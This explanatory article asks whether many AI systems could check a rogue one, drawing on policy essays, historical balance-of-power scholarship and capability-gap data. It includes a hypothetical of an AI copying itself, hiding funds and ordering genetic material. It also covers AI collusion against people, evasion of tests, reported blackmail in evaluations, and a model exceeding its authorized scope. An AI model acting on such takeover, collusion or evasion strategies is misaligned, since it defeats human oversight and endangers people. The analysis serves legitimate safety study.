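# Balance of Power Among Many AI Systems and AI-Enabled Defense

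## The argument that many AI systems would check a rogue one

A balance of power among AI systems is one proposed safeguard against an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains control of the world and people cannot regain it. The idea comes from politics, where states, companies and parties with competing interests restrain one another. Proponents expect that a dangerous AI system would face many others of about the same ability, most of them working for people, which would notice what it was doing and stop it. Critics answer that AI systems are far more alike than people are, and that some attacks succeed no matter how many defenders there are.

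Suppose that a company uses an AI system to run its data centers, and the system starts acting for its own ends. It copies itself onto rented machines elsewhere, moves money into accounts it has opened under false names, and orders genetic material from a laboratory. Thousands of other AI systems of similar ability are also in use. One guards the network that the copies have to cross, another screens payments at the bank, and a third vets the laboratory's customers. Sooner or later one of them flags something odd, the owners of the rented machines switch them off, and the incident causes little lasting harm.

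An *aligned* AI system tries to do what the people it serves want, and a *misaligned* one pursues something else. Misalignment can be trivial, as when a chatbot flatters users who want frank answers. A *rogue* AI system acts against the people responsible for it and tries to gain or use power they did not give it. A criminal who orders an obedient system to rob a bank is a different problem, called *misuse*. Arguments about the balance of power among AI systems often shift between the two problems.

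Developers train today's systems in stages. The first and largest stage produces a *base model*, from which the developer makes many later versions. *Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can reach a closed model only through a service the developer controls.

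The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two terms for what a balance of power is meant to prevent. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a state, an AI or an agreed institution, so it need not be a tyranny. In a *multipolar world*, several AI systems, or the groups that run them, hold comparable power. The *offense-defense balance* in a field is how much a defender must spend to stop an attack compared with what the attack costs. A field where the attacker has the advantage is offense-dominant.

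### The six conditions

The data center story ended well because several things went right at once. These are the conditions the argument needs.

1. **Several systems of comparable strength exist, and none pulls away from the rest.** If the rogue system finds a way to make itself far more capable within weeks, the system at the bank is no longer its equal.
2. **The systems do not all go wrong alike.** The bank's system may descend from the same base model as the intruder and have the same flaw.
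3. **They do not collude against people.** Systems with different goals and different owners might still do better by striking a bargain with one another than by serving the people who run them.
4. **The others can match what the rogue system does, and people permit them to.** The intruder can lie and steal computing power, while the system that hunts it may have to wait for a signature.
5. **Defense can hold wherever one success would be catastrophic.** A bank can lose money on Tuesday and recover by Friday. A pathogen, once it is loose, may allow no such recovery.
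6. **The resulting order keeps people's interests.** The other systems might defeat the intruder and still leave a world that they, or a handful of owners, run for themselves.

The first five conditions affect whether any single system takes over. Only the last supports the further claim that people would be safe, and defenders of the argument tend to pass over it quickly. The conditions come in degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A rival with a modest lead does little harm if defense is easy in every field, but even a tiny misaligned minority is too many if offense is easy. Easy defense doesn't help, though, if the defenders share the attacker's flaw or have joined the attacker.

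### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument briefly when TIME interviewed him in January 2024. Asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate built that urge into an AI, he replied, "It's my good AI against your bad AI." He said badly behaved systems would face "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as society has police and armies.

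The argument depends on the word "smarter", because LeCun expected good AI systems to stay ahead of bad ones, not merely match them. He wanted developers to publish their models so that progress would be fast and the bad systems would always trail. He also held that AI systems have no drive to dominate, since people set their goals and the human drive is a product of evolution. On that view, bad systems are exceptions that result from malice or poor design. The slogan is much less reassuring to anyone who thinks ordinary training could accidentally produce many misaligned systems.

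LeCun's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that no one would have one in a world of open models. LeCun replied that in the United States the police have a legal monopoly, but many private people own very powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI, and that what mattered was whether there is some way for AI to go right. This does not answer the objection. Police can check criminals because they are better armed, better organized and legally entitled to act, and giving everyone the same models provides none of those advantages.

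LeCun worried more about the alternative. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the case more carefully in a 2024 letter defending the open release of his company's models. TIME reported that he relied on outside scrutiny, which he credited with making open-source software more secure, to address accidental harms. As for deliberate harms, he wrote that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, "governments and institutions with more compute resources will be able to check bad actors". Compute means computing power, so the side with more of it could run much the same model on a larger scale.

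Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, replied in the same article that not all large actors are benevolent. The letter is about people who misuse AI, and it assumes that they have less compute than the authorities. That may not be true of a rogue system. One that emerged inside a leading AI company would start out next to some of the largest computing clusters in the world.

Zuckerberg extended the argument to AI itself in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, meaning an AI well beyond human ability, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would work better than it does now. Similarly, he argues that a lone owner of superhuman hacking skill could break into nearly anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to repair every system. To guard against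 AI escaping human control, he proposes that as many people and businesses as possible have agents aligned to their own differing goals, which "check and compete with each other", and that several leading labs build models with different values.

Platformer objected that this turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the worry is whether anyone can control the systems. That is a little unfair, since the essay addresses this worry, though its argument looks weakest there. Zuckerberg grants that a self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence, or better, out of each gigawatt of power, and so outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. For example, a system with 1 percent of the world's compute and a hundredfold gain in efficiency would have the equivalent of 100 units, against 99 for the rest of the world.

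Zuckerberg argues that Meta, the other leading labs and the cloud companies should build enough capacity to keep pace in self-improvement while still devoting the large majority of it to people's own goals. The capacity devoted to people's goals offers protection only if the efficiency gains from self-improvement soon reach it too. He writes that competitors copy innovations within months, but also that a two-month lead is incredibly valuable.

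Meta's conduct has drifted from the 2024 letter. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence might require the company to withhold some models, which Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read as a possible retreat from open release. Meta did retreat in April 2026 with Muse Spark, a departure from its open Llama models, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). The August essay then promised to resume some open releases. In October Meta announced two closed frontier models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and three days later published the weights of a different model, which can run on desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

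Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, which cites Bloomberg. So the public can download one model while the company keeps a more advanced one closed. Defenders may still have access to the closed model as paying customers, but the company decides what they may do with it and can cut them off. In the 2024 letter, defenders would hold models of a similar generation themselves. Meta also has a commercial stake here, having struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Fortune (2026) noted. That is a reason to read the essay with care, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

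Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would bring an existential catastrophe. Several of them concern whether one clever system could overpower a society. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from what other people have discovered and organized; "individual intelligence isn't the source of power". On this view, an AI system twice as clever as any human would get a larger share of existing technology, not technology twice as good. She points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

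From this she describes a world in which no system gets far ahead. Owners sell the work of their AI systems to many buyers, so new technology spreads. She argues that an AI system should be compared with a person who has the latest AI tools, and that buyers who cannot verify the system's goals have reason to prefer the person. In contests such as trials, AI prosecutors and AI defense attorneys both improve, so little changes. Corporations also have goals that differ from ours, can do things no individual can, and seek power, but other organized groups of people mostly limit the harm they cause.

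Grace's version requires only that no system builds up a private store of superior technology, whereas LeCun's needs good systems to hunt down bad ones. She is also more open about the argument's limits. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating, which would help a group of them act against people as readily as it would help a group act for people. The total amount of AI labor also matters. Systems that together slightly outdo von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, while systems equal to a million present-day civilizations probably can. She ends by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she does not see how one could think it overwhelmingly likely. The comparison with corporations is weakened by the fact that corporations consist of people, a problem she partly anticipates. A company trying to seize a country would need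 thousands of employees to go along with it, whereas an AI system might need only copies of itself.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, answers the argument directly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He treats the balance of power as one of three objections to his concerns about AI systems that act on their own. His one-paragraph reply has four parts, which do not all bear on the same condition.

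Amodei writes that people vary enormously, while AI developers broadly share their methods of training and alignment, and those methods "may fail in a correlated way". If a method leaves a hidden flaw in one company's model, it may well leave the same flaw in a rival's, and then the system defending a bank would not check the one attacking it. He mentions one sign of this, a test in which models from every major developer often resorted to blackmail, though how much such evidence shows is a separate question. His disagreement with Zuckerberg is factual. Zuckerberg expects several labs to produce models with different values, while Amodei expects the similarity of their methods to matter more.

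Training a base model is also so expensive that all the AI systems in use may descend from very few of them. Amodei expects the developer of a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it, so a world with many AI systems could contain only four or five distinct lineages. The number of independent lineages therefore matters more than the number of systems in judging how well they would check a rogue one. Systems with a common ancestor could fail in the same way, but they won't necessarily. Amodei describes base models as holding a wide range of humanlike characters, among which later training selects, so two descendants of one model could behave quite differently.

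His point about offense holds even if he is wrong on both of those. In a field where offense has the advantage, a small fraction of misaligned AI systems may be enough to cause serious harm, and good systems would not always be an effective defense. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some future technology could make civilization's ruin likely by default, generalizes the worry. The advantage of offense is the main objection to versions of the argument that concede a few bad systems and count on a well-behaved majority, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak's does.

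Amodei worries most about biological attacks, because they could kill so many people and are so hard to defend against. Zuckerberg also thinks biology needs more than a balance among AI systems. He relies on wide distribution of AI for computer security, but for biological weapons he wants governments to control the physical production and distribution of harmful materials and to speed up the approval of cures. He admits there are few precedents to judge by.

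Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust personal agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinize such agents, developers must have solved alignment. Amodei's essay warns that a flaw from training may not appear in tests or in small-scale use, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. Mass adoption would be good evidence that agents behave well when they book flights and answer mail, but much weaker evidence about what they would do on the rare occasion when they could seize power.

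Amodei argues that no one can simply rely on other AI systems to check a rogue one, but he does not say that a balance would be useless. His wording is hedged throughout, and he rejects the view that theory alone shows misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable.

Amodei's last reply is that the balance of power among people does not always work, though LeCun's example of the police, Zuckerberg's of courts and markets, and Grace's of corporations all depend on it. He writes that "some historical figures have come close to taking over the world". If the human balance has sometimes barely held, then showing that AI systems would check one another as people do does not make their balance any more reliable than the human one. People would also have little time to step in, because he expects powerful AI to work at ten to a hundred times human speed.

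## Why no person, company or state has come to rule everyone

Many rulers have tried to conquer every country they knew of, and some came close, as Amodei points out, but none has ever ruled the whole world. Before about 1500, no ruler could have sent an army to every continent, so this is weaker evidence for a natural balance of power than it seems. Regions whose states could all reach one another are a fairer test, and single powers have often come to dominate them.

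### What has limited human rulers

People are roughly equal in ability. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Nobody is clever enough to outwit a whole country alone, so anyone who wants to rule needs other people's help.

A ruler therefore depends on soldiers, tax collectors and farmers, who can refuse, work slowly or change sides. But most rulers have found enough people willing to serve for pay, out of fear, or because they hated someone else more. A conqueror can also exploit his enemies' dependence on their own people. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) note in *The Balance of Power in World History* that the Greek historian Thucydides often mentions cities that fell through treachery.

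Size itself makes an empire harder to govern. An emperor's orders might take weeks to reach a distant province, where the governor could keep the taxes or raise an army of his own. But Kaufman and colleagues argue that empires grew larger and more stable when rulers found better ways to administer them, and that faster communications let rulers control more land. They add that the whole international system can change rapidly when someone invents a much better way to govern.

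Rulers also die, and their heirs fight over the succession. In the online discussion of Daniel Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, one participant estimated that large premodern empires rarely grew much past 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split in a war of succession within a generation. The participant called this speculation, and the figures are rough, but they suggest that something kept empires from ruling anywhere near the whole world.

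Law spreads the power to stop a ruler among many people. A president who orders illegal arrests needs police officers, prosecutors and judges to go along, and each is more likely to refuse if the others seem likely to. Expectations about others can also help a small group of plotters take over a country with a large army, because once enough officers expect a coup to succeed, the rest have reason to join it.

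### Do states combine against the strongest?

The limit that matters most to the argument about AI is that weaker powers unite against the strongest one. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz turned this into a general theory. States have no government above them, so each has to look after its own security, and a state that grows too strong threatens all the others. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Waltz's claim that excessive power in one state or coalition "elicits the opposition of others". The others can form an alliance or build up their own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and institutions. Political scientists call both responses *balancing*, and joining the stronger side *bandwagoning*.

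Modern Europe fits the theory fairly well. Coalitions defeated Napoleon and Nazi Germany. The political scientist Christopher Layne has called it a "seemingly ironclad rule" of history since about 1500 that other great powers combine against and defeat any state that tries to become a hegemon, meaning one that controls the foreign policy of most other states.

But Waltz's theory was meant to hold for every system of states, and scholars had developed it to explain Europe, so evidence from Europe can't show that it holds elsewhere. Nine scholars tested it in eight case studies of premodern or non-European systems, including Assyria and its neighbors from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They published the results in a journal article, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues' *Testing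 Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), and in the book by Kaufman and colleagues.

For each system, Kaufman and colleagues asked whether power stayed divided among two or more leading states, and whether states at least tried to balance against a rising hegemon, even if they failed. The second question gave the theory another chance, since it could be right about how states behave but wrong about the result. The theory did badly on the first question. They report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

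Eight cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The team also counted a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, so Rome qualifies even though it never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. The results therefore show that one state can often dominate the states around it, but not that one state could rule everyone.

The book gives several reasons why balancing fails. Opposing a hegemon benefits every threatened state, including those that do nothing, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to the others. States often cannot tell in time which of several ambitious neighbors is the real danger. The rising power can buy off some of its opponents one at a time. Copying a stronger rival's reforms usually hurts powerful people at home, who resist. All of these could happen among companies that own AI systems. For example, a company that spends heavily on hunting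 a rogue system also protects competitors that contribute nothing.

Europe also had help from powers at its edges, most notably Russia and the United States, which intervened whenever one state threatened to dominate its center. In a contest over the whole world, no new state could come in from outside, although a new AI developer might play a similar part.

The United States since 1991 is a harder case for Waltz. In *Unrest Assured*, written about two decades after the Soviet collapse, Nuno Monteiro put American defense spending at close to half the world total and called the American military ten times as powerful as any other. No coalition formed against the United States. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, don't find this surprising because they think the theory applies to Europe and perhaps to some other continental systems, but not to the global maritime system.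 Sea powers care more about access to markets than taking territory, so other states have less reason to unite against them.

If they are right, the other states were safe partly because of what the strongest one wanted. That is not very reassuring about AI, because a balance among AI systems is supposed to protect people from a system with bad aims. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books and found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international relations, though he thought a weak version of the theory might survive. The long trend is also toward consolidation, with many small bands, tribes and chiefdoms merging into far fewer societies over the past 12,000 years, according to *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*.

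### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Kokotajlo, who forecasts how AI will develop, argues from the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru that a takeover can succeed with a much smaller advantage than a simple model suggests. In that model, an AI system starts in a laboratory with few resources, so it would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and brought down the Aztec Empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro set out for Peru about a decade later with fewer men, invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting, and kidnapped him. The Spaniards' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords, and many gave up metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and nearly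 as good. Cortés came close to losing his whole force more than once. Kokotajlo says that if he had seen only a list of what each side had, he would have guessed that the Spanish could beat a force ten times their size, but the empires they defeated were about ten thousand times their size.

He explains the gap by describing conquest as a process of winning people over. The conqueror convinces people that others will obey him, defeats one rival at a time, and uses each victory to recruit allies for the next battle, so a small force never has to fight everyone at once. Schweller similarly describes a world of bandwagoning as one where small local disruptions quickly grow into large ones.

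The most common objection is that the Spanish did not conquer Mexico by themselves. Kokotajlo himself says that 98 percent of Cortés's army were native allies. Mexico was home to many peoples hostile to one another, and some of them used the Spanish against the Aztecs. Kokotajlo can accept all of this, because he thinks takeovers work by recruiting allies.

Cortés's allies are also a problem for the argument that AI systems would check one another. They combined against the strongest power in their region, roughly as Waltz would expect, and ended up with a new and more distant ruler. Kaufman and colleagues warn more generally that states that join forces against an old hegemon may clear the way for the next one. An AI company or government that accepted a rogue system's help against a feared rival could make the same mistake.

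The other main objection is disease. Smallpox and other European infections killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, who had no immunity, and on this view the Spanish took over societies that were already collapsing. A defender of Kokotajlo can reply that if disease killed nine people in ten, an empire ten thousand times the size of the invading force would still be a thousand times its size. But a state that loses most of its commanders and officials in a few years may lose nearly all its ability to fight, so its power may fall much further than its population. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, written before he read the detailed histories, Kokotajlo expected to find that disease had mattered in Peru mainly by reducing the number of troops and helping to start a civil war. That would still be a large contribution, because Pizarro arrived in a country divided by that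 war.

Kokotajlo's third case avoids this objection. Between about 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took control of key ports around the Indian Ocean, where disease gave his side no advantage. But he had better ships and cannon, and he was seizing ports rather than whole empires.

The famous conquests are the successes among many attempts. Perhaps a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Much of the evidence also comes from the conquerors. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native people as childlike, so there is reason to distrust stories of European cunning.

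The cases show that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when opponents know of the threat in advance. Japan in the 1850s faced Western powers with far better weapons, and kept its independence by copying their industry and armies. People have been discussing AI takeover for decades, so they would be harder to surprise than Atahualpa was, unless the AI could hide what it was doing.

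### Which limits would hold for AI systems

People's abilities are nearly equal, and of the limits that have kept anyone from ruling everyone, this is the one that copying AI systems weakens most. Amodei expects millions of copies. Even if none were cleverer than a talented person, each would do a year's thinking in about a week at fifty times human speed. People could not match that without AI. Other AI systems might, if they had similar ability and computing power, but in some models of AI progress a small early lead widens.

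For now, AI systems still depend on willing human labor to build chips, run power plants and repair machines. A rogue system could hire people or trick them into working for it, as human conquerors have done, and workers can refuse only if they know whom they are working for. The need for human labor therefore offers some protection, but this will weaken as robots take over physical work and may eventually be very small.

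Coordination might be much easier for AI systems than for people. A general has to worry that his officers will betray him, whereas copies of one model share the same training and can exchange messages almost instantly. But identical training doesn't guarantee loyalty. Copies that aim for the same result in the world have strong reason to cooperate, while copies that each aim for their own survival are rivals. Copies also receive different instructions and information, which could lead them to disagree. How much the difficulty of coordination would limit a misaligned system therefore depends largely on what kind of goal it has, and no one can yet predict that with confidence.

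An AI system does not age and can keep copies of itself in several places, so people cannot wait for it to die. But it would still face something like the succession problem. To stay in power, it would probably have to build more capable successors, and it might be no better at making them share its goals than people are at making AI share theirs. That could slow a rogue system down, or lead it to improve itself only in ways it trusted.

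Supporters of the balance rely on coalitions more than on any other limit. AI systems working for people could watch for a rogue system and share warnings far faster than kings could, which would reduce the uncertainty that has often delayed human coalitions. They would do little about the temptation to leave the effort to others, because their owners would probably still decide whether to contribute. The members of a coalition also have to be independent of one another, and copies of one model may not be.

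The same problem affects law. If a government used one AI model to screen suspects, draft charges and run its guards, an illegal order that thousands of people could each have refused would instead depend on something closer to a single decision. The government could then break the law much more easily, even if the law stayed the same.

### Companies and states as a precedent

Like Grace, the programmer Kevin Lacker compares AI systems with organizations. He argues that companies and governments are already smarter and more powerful than any individual, and that people live with them by making them compete and by setting rules such as "no violence". Matuschak (2023) records this argument and replies briefly in a short note, *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He thinks the comparison only partly matches his worries about superintelligence. He sees no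 particular reason why a balance of power between such systems would benefit people or prevent their destruction. He also doubts that simple rules would work, and takes this to be the point of the *I, Robot* stories.

His replies are too short to settle the matter, and Lacker has a real point. Large companies often break the law, yet none runs the world. But the history is less reassuring than that suggests. In 1757 the army of the English East India Company won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal, largely because Mir Jafar, an opposing commander, had agreed to change sides. Within a decade the company was collecting Bengal's taxes, and it went on to rule much of India. The British government took over its territories only in 1858, about a century after Plassey. A stronger state, whose laws applied to the company's directors in London, eventually contained it.

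Companies and states are also superhuman in a limited way. A firm with 100,000 employees can do far more work than one person, but no part of it thinks better or faster than a person. A regulator can hire equally able people, read the firm's documents and persuade its employees to testify. An AI system that thinks much faster than its regulators, and has no human staff who might testify, would be harder to restrain in these ways.

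People have tools for controlling AI systems that no regulator has for controlling companies. A developer can record everything a model writes, test thousands of copies of it in invented situations, and retrain or delete it. These tools work only while the system runs on machines the developer controls, and only if the tests reveal how it would behave outside them.

Companies and governments may also become harder to contain as they use more AI. Employees have leaked documents about their employers' crimes, and soldiers have refused to fire on crowds. An organization that gave those jobs to AI systems would lose this check unless the systems also refused such orders or exposed such crimes.

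## How close the leading AI systems are in capability

Unlike people, who are born with roughly equal abilities, AI systems will stay roughly equal only if their developers keep catching up with one another, as they have so far. In mid-2026 the best released models from OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level, and the leading Chinese and open-weight models trailed them by about four to eight months on most measures. Whether that is close enough for one system to keep another in check depends on how fast AI is improving, what companies have built but not released, and who owns the computers.

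### Who has led, and for how long

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. No one benchmark can track progress over several years, because nearly all models fail it at first and pass it later. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's result from its ability. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch AI can also estimate which tests are harder and give more weight to success on those. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

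OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead among them, at 98 days.

Those figures make the contest look more fluid than it was, because companies' new models often overtook their own earlier ones. A long lead by one company is a bigger problem for a balance of power than a short lead by one model. OpenAI led without a break from September 2024 to March 2025 because its o1 replaced its own o1-mini. By Epoch's scores, it led again from April 2025, with o3 and its successors, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November.

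Some of these leads, however, were too small to matter. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and the uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide. Google's best score was 155.1 and Meta's was 154.6. At a rate of 14 points a year, that put them five or six months behind. Part of the gap reflects timing, since Google's score came from a model released in February.

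### How far the others trail

Epoch AI estimated that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch found the last date on which that day's best open-weight model would have matched the leading model. Its test was lenient, counting a match if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of repeated estimates of the scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate.

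Epoch thinks even these figures may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, supports this. The model looked about two months behind the American leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center for AI, put the lag at about eight months using its own set of tests, some of them private. DeepSeek's model was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to favor American companies.

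CAISI's method also translates a lead in score into better odds of solving a task. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, so it has an even chance when the two are equal. On the scale CAISI reports, every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly 13 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

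The gap has the most immediate consequences in computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that its findings do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

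How close two models look can depend heavily on the test. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, each model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

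Broader comparisons of the two countries disagree as well. Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3 percent on LiveBench, a public leaderboard, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

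A 3 percent gap on a leaderboard could amount to a few weeks of progress or many months, depending on how well the test separates strong models from very strong ones. Epoch's and CAISI's estimates are better evidence about time because they combine many tests and measure how fast the leaders were improving, but they still depend on how the lag is defined. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out that because models arrive in jumps, comparing a follower with the nearest leading model above or below it will misstate the lag, and that fitting a smooth trend to each side is probably better. The latest assessment is less favorable to China. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published in late November, warns that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

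### How a lead leaks away

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and anyone who can buy access to the stronger model can try it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results, since Moonshot faces allegations of having distilled American models. This is plausible because a distilled model learns only from what the rival's public version will answer, and public versions often refuse to help with attacks. Distillation might also pass on a rival's flaws, making AI systems more likely to go wrong together.

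Developers also learn from one another's published papers, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Meta is an example of how fast money and hiring can close a gap. Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of two models it released in April 2025, scored about 14 points below the leader on Epoch's index. Meta then set up a new laboratory and recruited heavily from its rivals, and a year later its Muse Spark was about 3 points behind.

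Publishing a model's weights is the most complete way to spread its capabilities, and AISI notes that the developer cannot withdraw the model afterward.

The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls over time. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 computing operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it labels that figure speculative. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released nine months later, scored slightly higher with about a fiftieth as much training computation.

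Several of these channels depend on the leader's choices. A company that publishes fewer papers and sells access to fewer models gives its rivals less to copy, so rivals have stayed close partly because the leaders needed customers. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a follower stay near the front but would not by itself put it in the lead.

### From a lag in months to a ratio

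A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the leader is improving. If some measure of ability doubles every *d* months, a follower *L* months behind trails the leader by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). A four-month lag is therefore a factor of two if the measure doubles every four months, and a factor of sixteen if it doubles every month.

| Measure doubles every | 2-month lag | 4-month lag | 8-month lag |
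|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

The four-month row is close to recent experience. The research organization METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of that horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. The 8-point gap between open and closed models would mean a roughly threefold difference in time horizon, so if the best closed model could do tasks that take a person 15 hours, the best open one could do tasks that take about five.

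Whether a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, as Zuckerberg remarked, therefore depends on the pace of progress. At the recent rate, two months give a 1.4-fold advantage, which a rival could make up in other ways. If AI begins to speed up AI research and the doubling time falls to a month, the same lead gives a fourfold advantage. Followers would then have to catch up four times as fast to keep the ratio at 1.4. AI could help them copy methods sooner, but it would do less to speed up the building of data centers.

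A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as powerful. It might have very little advantage in an argument or a negotiation. In computer security, a moderate lead can matter a lot, because an attack that gets only halfway may achieve nothing. Kimi K3 got more than halfway through the simulated network attack on average, but finished it in only one of ten attempts. The two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

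### What the public figures leave out

Epoch can score only models with enough published results. Its June 2026 table lists Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google system for mathematical research without scores, although AISI counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. The true gap between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore be larger or smaller than Epoch's index shows. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Because the model is unreleased, outside defenders cannot use it and rivals cannot distill it.

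This matters for the balance of power because a rogue system may well first appear inside a company, before release. Whatever systems rival companies have at that moment, including unreleased models, would have to keep it in check, and little is publicly known about those unreleased models.

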